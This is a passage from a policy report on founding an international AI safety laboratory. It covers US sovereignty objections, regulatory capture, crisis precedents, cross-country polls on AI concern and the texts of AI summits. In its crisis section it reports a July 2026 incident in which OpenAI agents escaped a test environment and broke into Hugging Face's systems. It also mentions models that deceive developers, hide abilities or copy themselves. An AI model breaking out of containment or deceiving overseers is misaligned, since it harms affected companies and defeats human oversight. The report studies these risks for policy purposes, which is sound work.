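It would not settle the complaint about priorities, because the founders could read the Panel's report and then study whatever they liked. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow scope can imply that advanced AI matters most, which would frustrate countries more concerned about missing out on the technology.

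The founders could give the Panel some influence by reserving part of the laboratory's budget for questions that the Panel chose. In the six-state example, A and B could give up a sixth of the budget and still break even, even if the reserved work did nothing for them. If that work persuaded developers everywhere to use the laboratory's methods, the founders' benefit would rise to 4.5 before the deduction, and they could give up as much as 44 per cent. Tests in neglected languages would be a sensible first use of the money. Access to computing power would still need separate funding. A contribution from the founders to Guterres's proposed fund would probably win them more goodwill in Bridgetown than a seat on the laboratory's board would.

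## The case against building a shared project now

Supporters of the plans described so far want joint work on AI safety to begin soon, whether it is started by a few allies, the United States and China, the middle powers or the UN. Others oppose this, at least for now. The Trump administration wants to protect America's lead in AI and its freedom to set its own policy. Critics of the big AI companies expect the companies to use safety efforts against their competitors. Researchers at Chatham House doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis forces them to.

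### National advantage and sovereignty

The country that leads in AI has the most to lose from a joint laboratory. Its companies might have to wait for common tests before releasing a model, and foreign staff might learn how those companies train their systems. Other governments might use the laboratory's findings to press for rules that the leader doesn't want.

The US objections to the UN's AI panel fit a wider skepticism about global cooperation. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Konstantinos Komaitis described a common belief in Washington that such cooperation simply helps China and dilutes American influence, and that a country that leads on innovation doesn't need to lead on rules. Komaitis thinks this is a mistake, so he may not have given the strongest version of the argument, but his description fits what the administration has said since.

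In mid-September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Ten days later, before his Washington summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

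By November Trump had softened a little. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him telling the television programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working on them with Democrats, but did not want regulation to put America in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly said China had no such restrictions; Chinese developers have to meet official security requirements.

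His next statement is harder to interpret. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has the same wording, but a Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has him opposing "globalist" regulation. Somebody may have misheard. If he opposes robust regulation, he would presumably reject strong rules at home too, whereas opposing "globalist" regulation is an objection to international control. The "globalist" version is easier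 to reconcile with what he had told *60 Minutes* less than two weeks before. He did not object to joint research in either version.

The administration has won some support abroad. G20 innovation ministers issued a joint statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. They also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Competition does little to reduce the dangers a safety laboratory would study, because almost none of the harm falls on a satisfied customer if a stranger uses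 the same model to make a pathogen.

At the same meeting the ministers adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which favour existing sector rules over new ones. Under the principles, governments should also consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. But the ministers also endorsed foundational research and voluntary international cooperation, and their main statement encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which is close to what UK AISI and CAISI do. A government could sign both texts and still help to found a safety laboratory.

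The unity was also rather shallow. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, used the G20 innovation ministers' meeting to call for a fair global system of AI governance based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel for setting standards.

### What a leader risks by sharing

The race between two states from earlier sections gives a rough idea of when the nationalist argument is right. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. A new method cuts the winner's risk of losing control from 15 to 10 per cent without slowing anyone down. The leader could develop the method in a national laboratory and keep it secret, or share it with its rival. These are the leader's expected payoffs:

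| Cost of a disaster to the leader | Nobody uses the method | Only the leader uses it | Both use it | Loss in the leader's chance of winning that would cancel the benefit of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.515 | 0.53 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 5 | −0.155 | 0.055 | 0.13 | 8.3 percentage points |

If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the leader gets most of the benefit from its own laboratory. Sharing adds just 0.015, so it would be a mistake if it reduced the leader's chance of winning by even two percentage points. If a disaster is five times as bad, sharing is worthwhile unless it reduces that chance by more than eight points. The nationalist objection is therefore quite reasonable for a government that sees AI as moderately dangerous, but much weaker for one that thinks a loss of control would be a catastrophe.

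How much a laboratory loses by sharing also depends on what it shares. A rival would learn much less from a published test for deception than from a model's weights.

The fear of losing control over policy is easier to answer, because the Project would only do research, which need not bind anyone. The United States could help pay for it and still ignore the results, though that might be awkward in practice. If the laboratory showed that an American model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Congress would ask questions and the EU might restrict the model's sale. But independent researchers could publish the same finding without American involvement. As a founder, the United States would at least have a say in the methods.

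Komaitis makes a broader version of this reply, arguing that a country that stays away from international discussions risks having to follow rules that others wrote. Recent events in the G20 don't support him well. Just over nine months after boycotting the Johannesburg summit, the United States hosted the ministers in Chapel Hill and got a text much closer to its own views. A country that powerful can make up for missing some meetings, but it would find it harder to catch up with a laboratory that had spent several years developing the tests other governments used.

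### Capture by the leading companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, used the phrase in November 2026 about a plan for legislation from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In an October 2023 joint statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, supporters of open-source AI had already warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

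These critics were talking about rules, but research could have the same effect if regulators later turned its results into requirements. If designing and running a set of safety tests costs a company £10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, and 20 per cent for one that earns £50 million. A large lab might believe in the tests and also be pleased that its smaller competitors couldn't afford them.

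The choice of research topics could also favour some companies. Researchers who worked mainly with closed models might regard monitoring users and withdrawing a faulty model as basic safeguards. A developer who has published a model's weights can do neither for the copies that other people run. If a government made those safeguards compulsory, it would in effect ban open-weight models, although nobody at the laboratory had intended this.

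Conflicts of interest are likely too, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. Britain already has an example at ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She did not allege that commercially valuable information had reached the company, but she asked what would prevent it. A joint laboratory would need to answer the same question before hiring its first director.

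However, companies have usually tried to weaken oversight. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition gives companies commercial reasons to resist transparency and verification. It cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. A laboratory that relied on companies for access to their models might therefore delay publishing bad results, or avoid embarrassing topics, for fear of losing that access. Outsiders would have trouble noticing.

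Publishing the results would solve part of the problem, because they would also help the leading companies' rivals. If the laboratory paid to design the tests and gave them away, the small company in the example might spend only £500,000 a year running them, or 1 per cent of its revenue. It would then be better off than if every company had to design its own. This works less well for tests too dangerous to publish, such as those for biological weapons. The laboratory would have to run those itself, and should do so for small developers on the same terms as for its founders.

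Publication would not stop the founding companies from steering the choice of topics. The obvious safeguard is to let them supply models and advice but give them no vote on what the laboratory studies or when it publishes. Companies might refuse those terms. But they would have plenty of influence even without a joint laboratory. Wilkinson and colleagues find that regulators already depend largely on developers' own reports and voluntary access. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to design the Project carefully, but a weaker reason not to build it.

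### Why a crisis might have to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues don't think better summits will produce serious international rules for AI. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights. Many other countries care more about getting access to AI than restricting it. Each of these positions makes sense as long as doing nothing does these countries little harm.

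A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and anyone who blocked an agreement would have to defend that in public. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and call their approach second-best, but they think governments should prepare for a crisis because the opportunity it creates may be brief.

One precedent they cite is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements on nuclear safety, but within five months of the accident governments adopted two conventions, on early warning and on emergency assistance. Governments could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them somewhere to negotiate.

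The banking reforms after the 2007–08 financial crisis are another precedent. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries also understood how the crisis was spreading. Poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

WannaCry is a much less convincing precedent. In May 2017 this malicious program, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that WannaCry produced "minimal international governance", because no international institution had the authority or the plans to respond. They also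 credit it with clarifying which attacks states consider unacceptable. But UN experts had been developing norms on this since at least 2015, so the attack mostly drew attention to existing work.

Opponents of building a shared project now treat COVID-19 as a warning. The official death toll exceeded seven million, yet the pandemic left few lasting international institutions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and many people stopped trusting experts.

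From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation when:

- everyone can see what went wrong;
- it harms all the major powers about equally;
- it happens in a field where people respect the experts;
- institutions for working together already exist.

The main cases were chosen for contrast, so they show how a crisis can lead to cooperation but not how often it does. An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Washington might blame Beijing and tighten export controls, and the two governments would be less willing to share a laboratory than before.

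### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, left the limits of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Politicians and officials in several places took up the subject over the following months, with varying degrees of connection to the incident:

- **Britain.** In the same letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked the AI minister what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. This was a question from a parliamentary committee chair, not action by the government.
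- **The European Union.** By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations.
- **The United States and China.** They announced their channel for AI incidents on 26 September, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. But they had agreed to hold talks back in May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) was describing plans for the first session by 21 July. The incident may have made the channel more attractive, but it did not start the process.

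By early December no joint institution had followed. Governments had needed about the same time after Chernobyl to adopt two conventions.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the incident met few of the conditions for a productive crisis. It hit one company rather than several major economies, and people could easily see it as OpenAI's mistake rather than a shared danger. Cybersecurity experts had the credibility to explain what had happened, but no international body was responsible for responding, which was also the problem with WannaCry. The incident therefore doesn't refute Wilkinson and colleagues, but it does weaken the simpler hope that any sufficiently strange failure will push governments into building something. People who want to wait for a crisis will probably be waiting for one that does far more damage.

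### Preparing before it happens

The precedents also undermine the case for doing nothing in the meantime. Crises mostly strengthened institutions that already existed, and negotiators moved fastest when they had a draft ready. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were ready to agree.

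For AI, they recommend ready-made agreements and formal crisis duties for national safety institutes. They also suggest teams of experts from allied countries who could respond quickly to an incident. They discuss a "CERN for AI" only briefly. They think a formal international organisation for crisis response may become feasible later, but that expanding the Network of safety institutes is the best starting point for now.

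That is a sensible order for emergency response, which needs people on call in many countries more than it needs a large laboratory. But an emergency team can only use tests and safeguards that already exist. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, the team can't check for that, however quickly it arrives. Research takes years, and so does building an institution. Governments took almost 17 months just to appoint the UN's panel of 40 scientists, who needed no computing power or access to secret models.

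If the chance of a serious AI crisis were 10 per cent a year and a laboratory took two years to set up, founders who began today would have about an 81 per cent chance of opening before the first crisis, while those who waited for a crisis would have no chance. The laboratory could start small, with a written plan for how governments would enlarge it in an emergency. The plan should specify who could ask for help, who would pay for extra staff and computing power, and which models the researchers could examine straight away. Governments and companies would find it much easier to agree on those terms before an accident than after one, when they might be blaming each other.

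## How differently countries see AI risk, and what this does to agreements

Governments are unlikely to agree terms for an AI emergency in advance unless they think one could happen. Ho and colleagues assumed that countries differ on this, and expected the most worried countries to start the AI Safety Project. Polls in dozens of countries have since found that publics differ more in what they hope to gain from AI than in how much they fear it. A government can also easily be unworried even when its public is worried.

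### What people told the pollsters

The most useful comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It also asked how much people trusted the United States and China to regulate AI effectively, but it put this question to a different group of Americans in March.

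| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Trust the US to regulate AI (%) | Trust China to regulate AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | 13 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 35 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 37 | 24 |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 24 | 38 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 62 | 61 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 50 | 57 |
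| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 79 | 79 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 64 | 27 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 58 | 21 |

Americans and Italians were the most likely of the 25 countries' publics to be mainly concerned, at 50 per cent, and South Koreans were the least likely. But many people chose the middle answer, and the countries differ much less when these people are counted with the mainly concerned. The combined share is 88 per cent in the United States, 85 in Britain, 83 in Japan and 77 in South Korea.

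Low concern in some countries partly reflects unfamiliarity with AI. In India 26 per cent gave no answer, and leaving them out raises the concerned share from 19 to 26 per cent. In Kenya 49 per cent had heard nothing about AI. Across the 25 countries, however, familiarity is a poor guide to concern. The correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned is only about 0.36. The Japanese had heard the most about AI but were less concerned than average.

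Views also differ widely within countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of Greeks aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea. In Britain, 47 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men were mainly concerned.

Pew did not survey China, but University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) did, as part of a study of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. On a five-point scale, 43 per cent of respondents in China said they were at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 70 per cent in Japan and 75 per cent in Brazil, where about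 half were in 2022. More than 80 per cent of the Chinese respondents felt optimistic and excited.

Japan's 70 per cent is far higher than Pew's 28 per cent, but both can be right, because a person can be moderately worried about AI and just as excited about it. A diplomat could therefore describe Japan as anxious or relaxed, depending on which survey they cite.

The Melbourne study also found that 56 per cent of people in emerging economies were worried about AI, compared with a little over 60 per cent in advanced ones. The two groups differed much more on excitement, at 74 per cent in emerging economies and 51 per cent in advanced ones. This fits the demands that developing countries have made at the UN. Their people expect more from the technology, so a safety project that offered them only protection would leave out much of what they want.

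Concern also seems to be rising in at least some countries. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found in June 2026 that 27 per cent of adults in Great Britain disagreed that AI would benefit them, compared with 14 per cent in November 2023. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, an average of 50 per cent of people said that products and services using AI made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts the figure for Britain at 62 per cent.

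India may be catching up with countries that worry more about AI. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that nervousness about AI rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. If that continues, a founding group of countries chosen because they were worried in 2023 could soon look arbitrary.

The World Risk Poll has the widest coverage, but its AI results date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that, of 125,000 people in 121 countries, about 39 per cent expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years and 28 per cent expected it mostly to harm them. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a new wave of 143,459 interviews in 140 countries, but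 its planners gave priority to climate change and disaster warnings. In China the pollsters used a web panel of volunteers instead of a random sample, so the poll is weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than its size suggests.

Public trust in a country to regulate AI may matter as much to a safety project as public worry about AI. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI was 53 per cent, against 37 for the United States and 27 for China. An American-led laboratory would start with more goodwill in Nigeria than in France, where only 21 per cent trusted the United States. Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the United States and China about equally, so they might not mind which of them was in charge. Pew did not ask people in other countries whether they trusted Britain to regulate AI.

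### Worry about daily life and belief in catastrophe

None of these questions is about catastrophe, so people who say AI worries them may be thinking of jobs, privacy or fake videos. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. People with those worries might prefer retraining schemes to a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers.

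The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of extinction risks, asks people to list "three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. In its latest American survey, 34 per cent did. In Britain, about 9 per cent of adults named AI in answer to a similar question, while 58 per cent named climate change and 42 per cent nuclear weapons. These were separate surveys, so the comparison is rough. People who named AI as a possible cause of extinction also may not think it likely.

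An earlier study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. Respondents used sliders to rate 18 kinds of harm, from loss of privacy to human extinction, on how likely each was within "the next decade or two" and how damaging it would be.

The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They were particularly concerned about misuse, such as terrorists making weapons with AI. Both groups thought extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar disasters were much less likely than economic or privacy harms, but would do more damage. The voters were also keener to slow AI down.

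More than half of voters and more than half of experts wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risk. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts preferred the companies. These results may overstate support for an international project, because the survey offered all three alternatives to companies as a single answer. Somebody who chose it might want a UN treaty but not an international laboratory.

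The samples also limit what the result can show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and got complete answers from 1.5 per cent of them, who may have been more or less worried than the rest. They recruited experts worldwide but voters only in the United States, so some of the gap between experts and voters could be a difference between countries.

Specialists' sharpest disagreements do not seem to follow national borders. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely or how close a loss of control is, but prominent Chinese scientists share the worst fears of some North American ones, and the UN's international panel agreed on a warning about catastrophe. Millions of people learned only recently that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*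 (2026) described how this happened in September, during an online panic after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, published a resignation post. The Pew and Melbourne surveys took place more than a year before the panic, so they do not reflect any effect it had on public opinion.

Governments' beliefs about the risk matter most for the Project, but no published survey contains estimates from real governments like those the six-state example assumed. Ho and colleagues may well be right that perceptions differ enough to decide who pays first, but the evidence consists of speeches, budgets and signatures, which governments produce for several reasons at once.

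### When a worried public has an unworried government

Public opinion would be a reasonable substitute if governments followed it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, assumes that policymakers in democracies respond to the public. The United States is a good test of this assumption because its people are among the most worried in the world and its federal policy has changed sharply.

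In October 2023 President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Public concern about AI hardly changed. Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it in August 2023, and 50 per cent in June 2025.

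According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 per cent thought it would go too far. Yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models.

The simplest explanation is that Americans were worried about AI but did not base their votes on it. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, and people who voted for the winner got his AI policy along with everything else he promised. Poushter and colleagues found that 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Many of the president's supporters could therefore be uneasy about AI but content to leave it to him.

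South Korea's public, by contrast, was the least concerned in Pew's survey, but its government hosted an AI safety summit in 2024 and its parliament passed a general AI law that December. Two countries are too few to establish a general pattern, but these were the survey's two extremes, and in both, public concern would have been a poor predictor of policy.

Public worry may matter more when it becomes urgent. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which placed it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. After the September panic, Trump went from dismissing guardrails to saying in November that he did not mind them. The timing fits with him listening to voters, but he was also preparing for talks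 with China and dealing with lab chiefs who wanted rules.

### Four summits and their texts

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI and issued a joint text at each. These texts are a rough record of what the governments could agree on.

| Summit | Main text | Risks in the text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also disinformation, bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
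| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Digital divides, concentrated markets, energy use, effects on work, unreliable information | About 60 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Security and trustworthiness in general terms; energy demand | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

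The number of signatories roughly tripled while the language about catastrophe weakened. The most specific text came from Seoul, where ministers described models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also promised to work, in time for the Paris summit, on thresholds at which risks would be too severe to accept without safeguards. The Paris statement praised the two earlier summits but contained no thresholds.

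None of the four texts is legally binding, so a government that signed gave up very little. Scholefield and colleagues similarly note that many researchers find AI diplomacy in general insufficient because so much of it consists of voluntary commitments and loosely defined principles.

### Why more signatures can mean a weaker promise

When countries see a danger differently, the easiest way to get them all to sign an agreement is to ask for very little. The clearest case is the New Delhi summit, where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and the United States still signed the declaration. A text that a government with that policy can sign comfortably does not commit anyone to much.

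The six-state example shows why this happens. Suppose an agreement requires every member to pay the same amount, and a state signs only if it expects to gain at least that much from the project.

| Payment required from each member | States that sign | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 2 |
| 1 | A, B | 2 |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | A, B, C, D | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | All six | 0.3 |

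To get all six signatures, the negotiators have to lower the payment to what F, the least worried state, will accept. They then raise less than a sixth of what A and B would have paid on their own. No equal payment covers the project's cost of 2.5, although the six states together value it at 3.85.

Requiring equal payments causes most of the trouble here. If each state could pay according to its own level of worry, the six states could easily afford the project. A laboratory can charge its members different amounts, whereas a declaration usually commits all its signatories to the same promise. Differences in how states see the risk should therefore do less damage to a research project than to a declaration or a set of common rules, provided the founders don't insist on equal contributions.

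Wording a declaration broadly enough for more countries to sign has some benefits. The United States, Britain and China all signed in New Delhi after the split in Paris, and officials who meet every year find it easier to call each other in a crisis. But anyone seeking members for an international laboratory would learn little from the list of 88 signatories about which countries might help fund it.

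### A new name for safety

Governments can also avoid open disagreement by changing the words they use. Summit hosts dropped "safety" from the title after Bletchley, using "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June, and the Network later dropped it too.

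Some American politicians associate "AI safety" with censorship or heavy regulation, but few object to testing whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon. Calling this work "security" or "measurement" can allow a government to keep funding it. UK AISI's letter to Burnham in November 2026 suggests that its new name did not stop it from studying how people might lose control of AI.

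When the British government announced the new name, it also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That probably made cooperation with the US government easier, but it removed a subject that matters a great deal to critics who find frontier safety too narrow, and so could put them off.

Vague names also postpone the argument over what safety means. Two governments can sign a declaration on "trustworthy AI" without noticing that they mean different things by it, but they would soon notice if they had to approve a joint research budget.

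### Smaller groups inside the larger ones

States that want more than the common text allows can form their own group. At Seoul, the leaders of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed a separate statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The Network grew out of that statement. In September 2026, 21 countries called for mandatory testing, and the Paris Call followed in November.

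These groups seem to support Ho and colleagues' forecast, although the Seoul group was not obviously made up of countries that were especially worried about AI. Pew surveyed nine of its ten countries, and the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 39 per cent. In the other 16 countries Pew surveyed, some of which took part at Seoul only through the EU, it was about 33 per cent. The difference is modest, and the group included South Korea, whose public was the least concerned of all those surveyed, but not Brazil, whose public was almost as concerned as America's.

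The ten are also rich, most of them are American allies, and they have scientists who can test advanced models. A government without such scientists gains little from joining a network of testing institutes, however seriously it takes AI risk. Whether a country joins a technical group may therefore depend as much on its ability to test models as on its concern about AI risk, and founders who wanted Brazil or Kenya in the Project would have to help them develop that ability.

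Smaller groups also give the keenest states somewhere else to work, so those states have less reason to spend time strengthening the common text. But the groups can produce something that other states may later want to copy, which a declaration rarely does.

### Signing for access or status

A government that signs an AI declaration does not always share the worry in the text. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm, but it also supported helping developing countries build their own AI skills. That help alone gave Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda good reason to sign. The Paris statement went further and put access to AI first among its priorities.

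China's choices about which summit statements to sign are easier to explain by status and access than by fear of AI. It signed at Bletchley, where its invitation, which some British politicians had opposed, gave it a place among the countries that would shape AI safety. It did not sign the Seoul text, which was the most explicit about dangerous models. It then signed in Paris and New Delhi, where the main themes had become inclusion and development, which matched its own proposals. This suggests that the danger described in a text had little effect on whether China signed. Chinese officials may still be worried, since China's own safety framework includes loss of control.

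Governments also gain status from hosting summits. India used the New Delhi summit to present itself as a leader of the Global South on AI, although its public was among the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey. A host government that wants status and faces relatively little public concern has more reason to seek many signatories than to insist on firm commitments.

Mixed motives among members are not necessarily a problem for a laboratory. A country that joins for cheap computing time may still use the safety tests, and Olson thought large groups usually needed separate rewards of this kind. But that country will probably leave if the computing time runs out, while one that joined out of fear will stay as long as the danger seems real. Founders planning a ten-year budget should not count both as equally committed.

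### Beliefs or interests?

This account assumes that beliefs about risk explain at least part of what governments do. On a rival view, they explain very little. States with leading AI companies protect those companies, their allies follow them, and other states ask for access. On this view, officials describe the risk in whatever way suits their policy, calling the danger exaggerated if they expect to win the race and urging caution if they expect to lose.

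Britain's behaviour gives this view some support. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A government concerned about AI risk might say that about a weak text, but a year later Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration, which was hardly more demanding. The United States also refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi. Wanting to stay close to Washington explains both British decisions better than a consistent safety standard does, although ministers may simply have regretted the row over Paris.

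The September 2026 call for mandatory testing also fits the rival view fairly well. Public concern does not separate the countries that signed from those that did not. Among non-signatories it ranged from 19 per cent in India to 50 per cent in the United States, and the signatories Canada and the Netherlands fall within that range, at 45 and 34 per cent. Having a leading AI industry to protect explains the split somewhat better, since the United States, China, Britain and France all did not sign. But Canada signed even though it has AI companies, and Japan and India did not sign even though neither is a leader in AI.

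Beliefs and interests are hard to separate because each can shape the other. A minister who spends the week with AI executives will probably hear more about opportunities than disasters. A government may also believe AI is dangerous and still race because it expects its rival to race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. An outsider who saw both racing might conclude that neither was worried.

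Better evidence would come from events that change either a country's beliefs about the danger or its interests, but not both. Suppose a respected team proved that a widely used type of model deceives its developers, and that this affected American and Chinese labs equally. Nobody's place in the AI race would change, so if governments then became much keener on joint research, their beliefs must have been the obstacle. Now suppose a country gained or lost a frontier lab without learning anything new about the danger. If its position on safety agreements then changed, interests would be the better explanation.

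Budgets and private conduct would also help show how worried governments are about AI risk. A government that dismisses the risk in speeches but quietly doubles its spending on testing is probably more worried than it admits, while one that signs every declaration but employs no testers is probably less worried than it claims. Researchers could compare each country's spending on testing with the size of its AI industry and with its officials' estimates of the risk, if the officials agreed to give them.

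How the founders should recruit governments depends on why those governments stay away. If they doubt the danger, the Project should let their scientists repeat its most alarming experiments. If they fear losing an advantage by cooperating, further experiments will not help much, and the founders would do better to offer computing time, protect members' secrets and make sure that rivals accept the same limits.

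## Whether the US and UK governments can lead

During 2026 the US government became much more worried about what advanced AI can do, and as a result Britain's testers temporarily lost early access to new American models. Ho and colleagues expected the two governments to lead because both took the danger seriously, but they did not discuss whether a worried government might prefer to keep the models to itself.

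It was reasonable to expect the US and UK governments to lead around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden's administration each announced an AI safety institute. Both leaders had left office by the end of January 2025, but their institutes continued under new names.

### Britain's testers

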